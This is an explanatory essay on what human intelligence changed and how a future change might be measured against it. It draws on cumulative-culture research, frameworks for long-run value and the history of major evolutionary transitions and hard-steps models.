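# Which Future Changes Could Matter More Than Human Intelligence

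## What human intelligence changed and how to measure a rival

Human intelligence is the set of mental abilities with which people learn, reason, plan and communicate. People have used it to settle nearly every climate on land, replace wild ecosystems with farms and cities, and alter the chemistry of the air. Writers on evolution and on the long-term future often rank it as the most consequential development on Earth. Candidates for a later change that could match or exceed it include machines that design better machines, artificial populations that evolve outside human control, individuals that merge into larger wholes, redesigned or copied brains, and the settlement of space. Comparing these with human intelligence requires an account of what human intelligence did and a scale on which something else could score higher.

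The comparison concerns adaptive changes, which are changes in how living or artificial systems gain, keep and use information about their surroundings to persist or reach goals. The evolution of eyes and the invention of writing are both adaptive changes, but an asteroid strike is not, even though it can remake a planet.

The oldest known source of such changes is evolution by natural selection, which needs three conditions: variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. Suppose that the moths in a wood vary in colour, that young moths resemble their parents, and that birds eat more of the pale ones. Each generation will then be a little darker than the last, although no moth has learned anything. In effect, the population's genes have stored the fact that the wood's bark is dark. But the three conditions can also be met without genes. Andersson and Czárán (2023) point out in *The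 transition from animal to human culture* that once animals learn from one another, selection can act directly on habits and ways of thinking.

### From social learning to planetary effect

The human case starts from social learning, which means learning from others rather than by trial and error alone. Many animals share this ability, including primates, whales, fish, songbirds and insects (Colagè and d’Errico, 2025, *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*). Unlike genes, which pass from parent to offspring once, at conception, learned behaviour can pass between unrelated animals at any age. Minnows, for example, learn from other minnows to recognise a predator, and the knowledge can spread in much less than a generation (*The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*).

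Most of this learning is imprecise. An ape that watches another crack nuts mainly learns that the nuts and stones are worth its attention, then works out how to use them for itself. Selection cannot improve a technique that each learner reinvents, so a second step seems necessary, in which learners copy the actions themselves accurately enough for variants to survive. Andersson and Czárán describe a problem with how this ability could have started. A poor copier usually does better to find its own solution, and even a good copier ends up with one fitted to somebody else's circumstances, so it is hard to see what advantage the first crude copying could have brought. It is also uncertain when faithful copying began. Many researchers place it at 1.8 to 2.6 million years ago, when early members of the genus *Homo* were making stone tools and spreading into new habitats, but Andersson and Czárán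 find unambiguous evidence of it only from about half a million years ago.

Their own proposal avoids the problem by treating the group, rather than the individual, as the unit that inherits traditions. When a community of apes splits roughly in half, each half carries away about the same mix of traditions. If some mixes help a community grow and split sooner, those mixes spread without any individual having to copy anything precisely. A computer simulation of the process behaved as they had expected, which suggests the idea is coherent. But the simulation was built from the hypothesis's own premises, so it is weak evidence about what happened two million years ago.

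Knowledge can accumulate when people pass it on reliably, by whatever route. Cumulative culture is socially learned knowledge that later learners build on, until no individual could have invented it alone. Researchers often compare it to a ratchet because each generation starts from what the last one reached. Colagè and d'Errico distinguish making better use of a natural phenomenon that people already exploit, such as by putting a better edge on a stone blade, from starting to use another phenomenon, such as heat or glue.

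Language made the ratchet far more effective. Experts can teach without it by tolerating a novice's interference, providing chances to practise, drawing attention to the right object or reacting to mistakes, but words improve nearly all of these methods. To estimate when language arrived, Colagè and d'Errico took 103 cultural traits from the Palaeolithic (the Old Stone Age) and judged what kind of transmission would have kept each one going across generations. They conclude that people could explain things overtly at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps by combining gesture with speech, and that the crucial period for modern language fell between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. They acknowledge a bias in this method, which relies on modern archaeologists' judgements of how hard a task is to learn. Biologists also class language among the major evolutionary transitions, the rare changes in how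 information is passed on.

Human knowledge came to affect the whole planet through food, shelter and energy. Clothing, fire and weapons let people live in climates for which their bodies are poorly suited. Farming then fed far more people per square kilometre, and coal and oil let each person use much more energy than muscles supply.

The result can be measured in mass. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2023) estimates the mass of living humans at about 390 million tonnes, domesticated mammals at about 630 million, wild land mammals at about 20 million and marine mammals at about 40 million. People and their livestock thus outweigh all wild mammals by roughly 17 to 1, and those on land by about 50 to 1. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham and colleagues, 2020) compares the mass of things people have made, mostly concrete, gravel, brick,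 asphalt and metal, with that of everything alive. Human-made mass was about 3% of living mass at the start of the twentieth century. It then doubled about every twenty years and equalled living mass, at roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. That comparison excludes the water in living tissue, and including it makes the crossover some years later.

Human bodies make up only about one ten-thousandth of the carbon in living things, so these figures must be due to something about what people know and do rather than to how many people there are.

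### Individual brainpower or cumulative culture

The search for a rival depends on what that something is. If the main cause was the power of individual brains, the rival to look for is a more powerful mind. If it was cumulative culture, a better way of storing and passing on knowledge might matter as much, even if minds became no cleverer. The cultural explanation is old. According to OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, the observation that inventions often come from time and collective effort rather than individual genius dates to 1714.

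The best-known attempt to separate the two causes, *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004), starts from an archaeological puzzle in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, but rising seas flooded the land route and cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the entire Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of those and hundreds more, including nets, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes.

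Some of the difference seems to have come from loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear from the record soon after. Fish bones disappear too, though one critic has suggested that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of butchered seals and that Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that his argument does not depend on fishing.

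His explanation is a model of copying. Everyone in a group of N people tries to imitate the most skilled member, for instance the best maker of nets. Copies are imperfect. A typical learner falls short of the expert by an amount α, the results scatter with a spread β, and a few learners, through luck or experiment, surpass the expert. The larger the group, the better its best member is likely to be: on the model's assumptions that person stands, on average, β × ln N above the group's mean. Imitation therefore lifts the mean by β × ln N, while copying errors pull it back by α − 0.577β. (The 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the statistical distribution that Henrich chose.) Together:

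change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If the result is positive, the skill improves. If it is negative, the skill decays, although nobody has become less intelligent. The result is zero at a critical population size, N* = e^(α/β − 0.577). With invented numbers, a simple skill with α/β = 5 needs about 83 linked learners to survive, and a harder one with α/β = 8 needs about 1,670. If rising water cuts a network of 4,000 learners down to 800, the simple skill keeps improving and the hard one starts to decay. Henrich sees this pattern in Tasmania, where basic stone-working held up or improved while complex tools disappeared.

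In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both the model and its application. The link between population size and complexity disappears if people learn only from their parents, from someone picked at random, or from the majority. They also argue that the archaeological evidence does not fit the model. According to *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), an account from Leiden University, to which one of the four researchers belongs, no data support the inference that modern behaviour emerged while populations were growing, and the Tasmanian record itself conflicts with the models' predictions. The same four researchers extended the argument in *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016).

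Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out in their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the original paper already covered learning from parents. If learners copy the expert a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. Change slows, but the critical population size stays the same unless p is zero. They cite field evidence that people first learn from their parents and later update from better performers, and laboratory experiments in which larger or better connected groups accumulated more skill. Some of those experiments also reproduced the kind of loss seen in Tasmania.

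The reply succeeds on the logic of the model but is weaker on the archaeology. Henrich and colleagues leave Tasmania for a separate paper and call it one case among many. They also dismiss several negative findings because these relied on census counts, while the theory concerns the number of people who share information. That is a fair reading of the theory, but archaeologists can seldom measure how many people shared information 8,000 years ago, so this defence also makes the theory harder to test against prehistory.

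Neither outcome gives much support to individual brainpower as the explanation. The people on both sides of the strait were modern humans from the same continent, yet their toolkits differed by hundreds of items. Whether or not population size explains the gap, it must come from what people inherited socially or had reason to use.

Insects pose a different challenge to the cultural account. If cumulative culture set humans apart, other animals should lack it, or at least lack the part that matters. One proposed dividing line is the ability to learn from others what one could never have discovered alone. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box that a bee could open only in two steps. It had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab that rotated the lid and uncovered sugar solution.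 Three colonies without a trained demonstrator were given closed boxes for three hours a day, two colonies for 12 days and one for 24. No bee opened a box, though one pushed a blue tab all the way and then stopped.

Even training a demonstrator took about two days, and the experimenters succeeded only by putting a temporary reward under the blue tab and later removing it. They then paired 15 untrained bees with demonstrators, for at most 13.3 hours in total. Five of the 15 learned to open the box without receiving a reward for the first step. All five had watched a demonstrator that squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. Five other bees watched a demonstrator that made two separate pushes, and none of them learned to open the box.

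The samples are small. People invented the trick and used rewards to guide the bees through learning it, and no bee improved on it and passed the improvement on. In an earlier experiment, experimenters repeatedly swapped new homing pigeons into a pair, and the pair's route grew more efficient step by step, but a single pigeon could in theory have found the final route. Through culture, people repeatedly build on earlier solutions, as the pigeons did, and in doing so go beyond what they could discover alone, as the bees did.

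Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, therefore no longer treat accumulation as what sets human culture apart. They compared human culture with animal cultures and with two other forms of inheritance: epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit chemical marks that regulate genes without changing their sequence, and parental effects, in which a parent's condition or behaviour shapes its young. They found accumulation and accurate transmission outside human culture too. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), from Morgan's university, gives examples. A young leafcutter ant queen carries a mouthful of her mother's fungus to her new colony, and after millions of years the cultivated fungus differs genetically from the wild kind. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex. After weighing seven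 other explanations, Morgan and Feldman concluded that human culture differs in scope, because it can keep going while the other systems run into limits and stop. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already linked the distinctiveness of human culture to open-ended evolution.

Morgan attributes this to how people handle sequences of actions. Making breakfast for his sons involves fetching equipment, combining ingredients in order, cooking while watching the temperature, and serving. Each is a subgoal with its own steps. If other animals cannot easily imagine long sequences or subgoals, their traditions will stop growing when the next improvement requires either.

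This hypothesis about cognition is hard to verify, because a process that will never stop looks the same as one that has not stopped yet. But it clarifies the dispute over causes by tracing culture back to a mental ability of individuals. A cognitive difference is the best candidate for what separates people from other animals that have traditions. Over the past 10,000 years, however, brains have changed little while people's effect on the planet has grown enormously, so most of that growth has to be cultural. Cumulative culture is then the main cause of the scale of what humans did, building on a cognitive change that removed a limit. A rival could give minds abilities that no human has, or connect and preserve knowledge better than human culture can.

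### Yardsticks of importance

Tonnes of concrete are easy to compare, but they measure only physical disturbance, so a change that ended all disease would barely count. There are several other measures.

One measure is money, with the total wealth people have accumulated treated as the value of their intelligence. Advocates of general collective intelligence, a proposed system for joining groups of people into one problem-solver, argue that only humans can represent value abstractly enough to store and trade it without limit, so an equally important change would allow much more value to be stored. But prices exist only in human markets. Photosynthesis has no price, so it would score zero, even though nearly all the food in those markets depends on it. An artificial population that never traded with anyone would also score zero, however much it changed the Earth. Total wealth also doesn't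 show how long that wealth will last.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) grade technologies by the kind of change they bring to society rather than by prices. To qualify, a change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time. A change is narrowly transformative if it mainly affects one domain, as nuclear weapons did warfare, and transformative if it reaches most important aspects of life, as electricity did. It is radically transformative if it also shifts the measures of human progress and well-being as drastically as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They wrote these definitions for artificial intelligence, but breadth, extremity and irreversibility apply to any candidate. They also caution against looking for a single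 invention, because radical change historically seems to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with social conditions.

The comparison with the industrial revolution comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser (2019) charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. The agricultural revolution is absent because most of it happened before anyone kept records. Muehlhauser also distinguishes when a change becomes more or less settled from when its effects arrive. He suggests that by 1810 the eventual impact of industrialisation may have been close to guaranteed, though most of it was still to come.

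Both scales are inadequate for a comparison with human intelligence. Their top grade is an event like the industrial revolution, which was only one of the changes human intelligence brought about. A technology could reach that grade and still be just one more event in human history. The scales also measure human welfare and power, so they have no natural way to register a change that matters mainly to other beings, or one after which no humans remain.

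MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a scale without a fixed top. They consider a state of affairs, say the existence of a civilisation, that some event brings about or prolongs. Significance is how much that state matters per unit of time. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time for which it would not have held without the event. The product of the three is the value that the event adds:

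long-run value = significance × persistence × contingency

Their worked example has four periods in which a state of affairs would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value if it were present. It is present in periods 2 and 3 without the event, and in all four with it. Persistence is 4, contingency is 0.5, and significance is 4.5, the average value of the two extra periods. The product is 9, which equals the total value of those two periods.

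The framework matters most when the factors rank changes differently, such as when one change is intense and brief and another is mild and very long-lived.

| | Significance per year | Persistence (years) | Contingency | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense, brief change | 10 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Mild, lasting change | 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 200,000 |

The intense change matters five times as much in any year, and each year it lasts is five times as likely to be credited to it. Even so, the mild change matters 40 times as much overall. The two would be equal if the intense change had a significance of 400, or if the mild change lasted only 25,000 years. People living through both would rank the intense change higher, because significance is what they would notice.

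The numbers are only as accurate as the guesses behind them, and persistence is the hardest factor to guess. If a change has a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 1% chance of lasting a million, its expected duration is 10,990 years, of which 10,000 come from the unlikely case. An argument that some future change matters most can therefore rest almost entirely on a small probability of extreme permanence, and it is worth checking whether it does. MacAskill and colleagues also warn that one cannot in general multiply separate estimates of each factor's expected value, because the expected value of a product usually differs from the product of the expected values.

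The basic definitions also work best for events that make a state of affairs last longer. If an event makes an existing state better or worse without changing its duration, the extra time is zero, and calculating significance would require dividing by zero. Much of what human intelligence did was of this kind, because it changed a living planet that would have remained alive anyway. MacAskill and colleagues sketch a variant that avoids this problem. Significance is the average value over the whole duration, and contingency is the share of the total value that depends on the event. In their four-period example, significance is 3.75 and contingency is 0.6, and multiplying these together and by the 4 periods gives 9 again.

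In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord illustrates the same idea by drawing the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, and the value of changing course is the area between the old curve and the new one. The curve could extend very far, since our species is about 300,000 years old, a typical species lasts roughly a million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion more. Ord's method works only if value can be at least roughly quantified and assigned to particular times. It therefore excludes some ethical views, such as the view that what matters is the average well-being of everyone who will ever live, and it doesn't cover moral considerations that aren't about value, such as unbreakable rules.

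Both methods need a theory of what has value, which is a drawback because people will disagree sharply about value in a world full of artificial minds. It also means that a change can be hugely important and bad. A catastrophe that permanently emptied the Earth, for example, would have a large negative product. Still, no other measure here counts duration or can rank photosynthesis, human intelligence and an unbuilt successor on one scale. The other measures are useful as inputs. Mass and income help to estimate significance, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test of irreversibility bears directly on persistence.

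### The accounting problem

Humans would build most of the candidates, which complicates the comparison. If people create a machine that outperforms them in every respect, one could credit human intelligence with everything the machine goes on to achieve. On that reading, nothing made by humans could outrank human intelligence.

Crediting a cause with everything its products do is a problem because the same rule applies to causes that came before humans. Human intelligence depended on brains, and brains depended on the first nervous systems, which appeared hundreds of millions of years earlier. Under this rule, the first nervous systems mattered more than human intelligence, and the first living cell mattered more than both.

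Suppose, using invented numbers, that nervous systems alone produced 1 unit of long-run value, that human intelligence added 10, that a machine successor would add 100, and that each is impossible without the ones before it. Three ways of assigning credit for the total of 111 units give three different results.

| | Value added to what existed before | Value lost if it had never happened | Each gain split equally among its necessary causes |
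|---|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems | 1 | 111 | 39.3 |
| Human intelligence | 10 | 110 | 38.3 |
| Machine successor | 100 | 100 | 33.3 |

A natural way to measure "counterfactual importance" is to ask what the world would lose without each change. The three answers add up to 321, nearly three times the value that exists, because the losses overlap whenever one change is a precondition for another. The equal split avoids this double counting (it is an instance of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing joint gains), but it also favours the oldest cause. In any chain of this kind, both rules rank the earliest link first or tied for first, whatever the numbers, so neither is useful for finding out whether a future change could matter more.

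The ranking depends on the facts if it counts only what each change added to the world as it stood just before. People tacitly use this rule when they rank human intelligence first. They credit cities and vaccines to human intelligence rather than to DNA, even though genes built the human brain.

The result can depend heavily on the choice of comparison, though. MacAskill and colleagues define contingency relative to "the salient alternative or status quo". Suppose a machine successor would last a million years. Its contingency is 1 if the alternative is a world in which nobody ever builds one. If another team would build the same thing ten years later, only those ten years depend on the first team, and contingency falls to 0.00001. The first comparison is right for judging how much the arrival of such machines matters, and the second for judging how much a particular laboratory's decision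 matters, provided that the other team's version really would have been the same.

The definition of adaptive change suggests that a human product counts as a new change, rather than as more human culture, if it gains, keeps and uses information through a channel of its own. The printing press multiplied copies, but people wrote the books, read them and decided which to reprint, so its effects belong to human culture. So do the effects of a machine that needs engineers for every improvement, however large its output. A machine that finds its own improvements and passes them to its successors would be related to human culture roughly as culture is related to genes. For a time, many real systems will get some of their improvements from people and the rest from machines, and any division of the added value between the two will be an estimate.

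## Earlier changes of comparable scale in the history of life

Other adaptive changes remade the living world before human intelligence did. The best-known list of them is from 1995, when the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described eight major transitions. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives these in order. Szathmáry (2015) reduced them to seven in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*.

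| 1995 list | 2015 revision | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules in compartments | Protocells, the simplest early cells | Genes that had competed began to reproduce together |
| Chromosomes | A late phase of protocells | Linked genes began to copy in step |
| DNA and protein | Genetic code and translation | Genes began to specify proteins instead of doing the cell's chemical work themselves |
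| Eukaryotic cells | Eukaryotic cells | Two kinds of cell merged into one |
| Sex | Part of eukaryotic cells | Offspring began to combine genes from two parents |
| (absent) | Plastids, such as the chloroplasts of plants | Cells took in a partner that lives on sunlight |
| Multicellular life | Multicellular plants, animals and fungi | Cells stayed together and specialised |
| Colonies | Eusocial societies, such as ant colonies | Some members began to breed and others to work |
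| Human societies | Societies with natural language | People began to use symbols with complex grammar |

Eukaryotic cells, which make up every animal, plant and fungus, have a nucleus and mitochondria, the small bodies that release energy from food. Szathmáry removed sex as a separate entry on the list partly because it seems to have arisen along with these cells. Another reason is that mating pairs don't become parts of anything larger, and they produce offspring rather than new mating pairs. He leaves open whether sex will have to return to the list. He added plastids because they came much later than mitochondria, in cells that were already well established.

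### New inheritance systems and new individuals

The list mixes changes in inheritance with changes in cooperation, and Szathmáry accepts that it has been described as two overlapping books, one about each.

New inheritance systems usually begin with limited heredity, meaning they can pass on only a few types, far fewer than there are individuals. A system has unlimited heredity when its possible types outnumber all the organisms that have ever lived. A gene 1,000 letters long, written in the four letters of DNA, has about 10^602 possible sequences, so evolution will never produce them all. Language also has unlimited heredity, because speakers can combine a modest vocabulary into sentences that nobody has used before.

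A transition in individuality occurs when separate reproducers become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* (La, Grochau-Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual course. A group does something its members could not do alone. Some members then take the benefits without contributing, and the group lasts only if it evolves ways to suppress them. Later, members specialise in either survival or reproduction. They can then no longer live independently, and selection acts mainly on whole groups.

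How a group holds together depends on whether its members are related. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* uses the biologist David Queller's distinction between fraternal transitions, in which the partners are relatives, and egalitarian ones, in which they are not. The animal body arose through a fraternal transition. Its cells descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes, so when a skin cell dies without descendants, copies of its genes can still reach the next generation through eggs or sperm. The eukaryotic cell arose through an egalitarian transition, when a bacterium began living inside an archaeon (a microbe from a separate branch of life) and became the mitochondrion. Neither partner could produce the other, so both had to keep reproducing, and the union lasted because they did so at about the same rate.

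La and colleagues would separate changes in how information is passed on from changes in what counts as an individual. In their view, the genetic code and language changed only the first. Szathmáry disagrees about the code. He suggests that early cells with partly different codes merged and that their proteins came to need building blocks from both codes, after which neither code could survive alone. Either way, a successor to human intelligence would not have to be a new kind of individual.

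### Energy and the delayed effect of photosynthesis

Photosynthesis is missing from both versions of the list. It gave the bacteria that first evolved it a new source of energy, but not a new inheritance system or a new level of individuality.

The biologist Olivia Judson divides the history of life into five energy expansions, based on geochemical energy, sunlight, oxygen, flesh and fire. Each source remained available after the next one arrived. The earliest organisms lived on reactions between chemicals from rocks and water, and photosynthesis later let organisms use sunlight. One form of photosynthesis released oxygen, which lets organisms extract far more energy from food than fermentation does. Flesh became a source when organisms, especially animals, began to eat other living things, and fire became one when people learned to burn wood and later coal. Geochemical energy and sunlight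 were available from the start, whereas oxygen, flesh and fire depended on earlier evolution.

Oxygen had the largest effect on the planet, but it took a long time to build up in the atmosphere. Cyanobacteria use sunlight to split water, build sugars with the electrons and release the oxygen. At first, gases such as methane and hydrogen reacted with the oxygen and removed it. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) reports one view that oxygen production overwhelmed these gases within about 100,000 years, and another that this took hundreds of millions of years, perhaps because the Earth's crust and volcanoes had to change first.

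In the Great Oxidation Event, no later than 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, oxygen permanently rose above 0.001% of its present level. For most of the next two billion years it was probably at 1 to 10% of today's level, though some estimates are lower. It settled near the modern level only 420 to 400 million years ago. The first eukaryotic cells probably needed between 0.001 and 0.4% of today's level. People need more than half of today's level to live anywhere permanently, and open fires need about 88%. The air therefore could not have reliably supported human life for the first 91% of the Earth's history.

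Mills and colleagues argue that once oxygen-producing photosynthesis existed, an oxygen-rich atmosphere would probably have followed eventually, though they acknowledge that on a planet with different rocks, oxygen production might never exceed the reactions that remove it. If they are right, a microbe may have determined the planet's future hundreds of millions of years before the atmosphere showed any lasting change. Muehlhauser suggests a similar but far shorter lag for industrialisation.

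### How the ranking depends on the yardstick

Photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell and human language change places when the measure changes.

| | Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | Eukaryotic cell | Human language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical effect | About 1,200 trillion tonnes of oxygen in the air | Small at first | A share in about 1.1 trillion tonnes of human-made things |
| Stored wealth | None | None | Nearly all of it |
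| Breadth | Almost every habitat on the surface | Mostly microbes at first | Most aspects of human life |
| Duration so far | At least 2.2 billion years | At least 1 billion years | Probably 100,000 to 200,000 years |

The oxygen that photosynthesis has added to the air weighs about a thousand times as much as everything people have made. The air weighs about 5,100 trillion tonnes, and roughly 23% of that is oxygen. But the oxygen built up over nearly two billion years, at an average net rate of about 600,000 tonnes a year. Human-made mass grew by about 27 billion tonnes a year in the two decades before 2020, more than 40,000 times as fast. Language isn't responsible for all of that growth, since farming and fossil fuels contributed too.

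Duration again favours photosynthesis. If photosynthesis has lasted 2.3 billion years and language 150,000, and both were equally contingent, language would have to matter about 15,000 times as much in an average year to matter as much overall. People who think that only conscious experience has value may accept a ratio like that, because life on Earth was mostly microbial for most of those 2.3 billion years, but people who value living things for their own sake probably won't.

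That comparison also leaves out the future, which partly determines how language ranks against photosynthesis. The brightening Sun limits how much photosynthesis on Earth can still add to its total. If what language started lasted another billion years, it would have lasted several thousand times as long as it has so far.

The eukaryotic cell's rank among these changes depends more than any other's on how importance is measured. Mitochondria supplied more energy per gene, which made larger genomes possible, yet eukaryotes left little visible mark for hundreds of millions of years. The cell probably ranks last if the measure is what each change added to the world at the time, but it ranks above language if the measure is what would be missing without it, because animals could not have evolved without eukaryotic cells.

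### The origin of life as a special case

Koonin (2026), in *The first major transition*, argues that the origin of life differs in kind from every later transition. He calls the later ones "business as usual" because the partners in them were already living things under natural selection. It is far from obvious how copying or selection could begin when there were only chemicals.

Koonin distinguishes between reproducers and replicators, which every modern cell combines. A reproducer is a compartment that grows and divides, such as a fatty bubble containing a self-sustaining set of reactions. A replicator is a molecule, such as RNA, that carries information in a sequence of chemical letters. He argues that reproducers came first, because copying a sequence takes a steady supply of energy and building blocks. Short replicators could then have formed inside the bubbles, initially as parasites,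 until some happened to speed up reactions that helped their hosts.

In a computer simulation of this process, bubbles with replicators outcompeted empty ones only if some of the replicators were useful and copying occurred about once per division. Replicators that copied faster used up the materials their hosts needed, and both died out. Uneven division also helped, because some daughter bubbles then received only useful replicators by chance, and their descendants took over.

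The simulation begins with compartments that can already divide, so it shows how selection could have recruited genes rather than how the chemistry began. Being different in kind also doesn't make the origin of life more important on any of the yardsticks. But Koonin's distinction limits what we can learn from the comparison, because human intelligence and anything people build start in a world where selection already operates.

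### Estimating improbability from dates

It is hard to judge how much these changes depended on chance with only one planet to study, so researchers have tried to estimate how likely they were from when they happened. The physicist Brandon Carter began this effort in 1983. He asked why people appeared when the Earth was about 4.6 billion years old, roughly halfway through the Sun's stable life of 10 billion years. The two timescales are surprisingly close, since nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution with the life of a star.

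Carter considered how long evolution typically takes to produce intelligent observers. If it takes much less time than the Sun can keep Earth habitable, people should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it takes about the same time, the match would be a coincidence. If it takes far longer, most planets would become uninhabitable before observers evolved, and on the few where observers did evolve, they would mostly appear late. Carter preferred this last explanation because observers can only find themselves on a planet where they evolved.

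His hard-steps model makes the idea precise. Suppose intelligence requires n steps in a fixed order. Once one step has happened, the next has a small, constant chance of happening each year, and its average wait, b, is much longer than T, the time for which the planet stays habitable. Then:

chance of completing all n steps within T ≈ (T/b)^n ÷ n!

If a planet must complete four steps within 5.5 billion years, and each step takes 100 billion years on average, fewer than one in two million succeeds. Doubling the available time would make success about 16 times as likely. According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), researchers have applied the same mathematics to cancer since 1953, treating rare mutations as the steps, and have confirmed the predicted pattern in the timing of cancers.

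On the planets that succeed, the n dates fall uniformly at random across the window of length T, because each step is so unlikely in any given year. They divide the window into n + 1 intervals with an average length of T/(n + 1). As Hanson (1998) pointed out in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, the last interval, which is the time left after the final step, follows the same distribution as the gaps between steps. The spacing doesn't depend on the average wait b, and is the same whether a step takes 100 billion years on average or 100 trillion. It can therefore suggest how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

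Carter assumed that life on Earth had about another 5 billion years, and setting 10/(n + 1) equal to 5 gives one hard step. Later estimates put the remaining time at only about a billion years, and setting 5.6/(n + 1) equal to 1 gives between four and five steps. Carter revised his own number to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) assumed four steps (life, eukaryotic cells, sex and intelligence) and used the dates of those steps on Earth to estimate how long each typically takes. They started by treating every order of magnitude as equally likely, from the time a bacterium takes to divide to far longer than the age of the universe. They also corrected for the fact that no observers arise on planets where the steps fail. They concluded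 that the expected waits probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

The result depends heavily on that starting range. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues prove that the evidence never counts decisively against longer waits. The dates therefore can't distinguish a very hard step from an almost impossible one, and the wider the range of extreme waits someone considers, the rarer intelligence will seem. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* attributes the choice of four steps to an assumption that four data points are better than two. There may be fewer than four, because sex and the eukaryotic cell probably arose together, and if so they are better treated as one step.

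Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They chose the five most popular published candidates: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.93 billion that the hard-steps model gives for five steps in 5.6 billion years. The longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. They acknowledge that this even spacing makes the model more plausible.

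The spacing may be too regular. With the random timing the model assumes, four gaps would fall within a factor of three of each other only about one time in ten. That isn't enough to reject the model, but it makes the even spacing weaker support than it looks.

Mills and colleagues propose instead that each step became likely once the environment allowed it. Animals could evolve only after oxygen levels rose, and humans only after they rose much further. A step might then appear only once in the record because the first lineage to take it filled the available niche or changed the planet in a way that prevented others from taking it. Early cyanobacteria may have outcompeted any rivals that were still evolving the same chemistry. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and a version of it could still hold if oxygenation was a lucky geological accident. They suggest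 looking at the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets. If oxygen is common on the older ones, oxygen-producing photosynthesis was probably not a hard step.

An early date does not show that a step was easy, either. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* raises the possibility that some rare steps had to happen before quicker alternatives that led to dead ends. For example, a simpler genetic code might have formed more readily, taken over and supported only simple life. On planets that avoided this, the rare step would have had to come early.

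Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, ask what would make an evolutionary step hard. An algorithmic bottleneck, as they define it, involves a symbolic code, machinery to interpret it, and a loop in which the coded information helps to specify that machinery. The genetic code meets all three conditions, since genes specify the proteins that cells use to read genes. Neither the code nor its interpreter works without the other, so they have to emerge together. The code C specifies the interpreter I, so I = f(C), and the resulting organism preserves the code, so C = g(I). Evolution has to reach a pair that satisfies both equations at once.

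Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to argue that such a pair may resemble a mountain pass. A ball rolling down a ridge reaches the pass only if it stays on the ridge line, and the slightest push sends it into a valley. They identify only two transitions as bottlenecks, the genetic code and symbolic language. The parallel seems looser for language. Genes specify the machinery that reads them, but sentences don't build brains, although children do learn to interpret language by hearing it. Prokopenko and colleagues present the general claim as a conjecture. Their two bottlenecks nearly match the two steps Carter originally proposed in 1983, the genetic code and the last breakthrough in the development of the brain.

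### Hindsight in lists of transitions

People drew up all these lists in hindsight, often by working backwards from humans. *Early evolution without a tree of life* compares the 1995 list with two others. One, by the biochemist Nick Lane, includes sight, warm blood, consciousness and death, while an earlier list of Koonin's includes viruses and the main animal groups. Only the eukaryotic cell appears by name in all three. The eight hard-steps publications that Mills and colleagues surveyed propose two to ten steps, and the only steps they all include are the origin of life and *Homo sapiens*. People still propose additions. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, notes that the nervous system has long been a plausible candidate and that Szathmáry and Maynard Smith had considered adding it.

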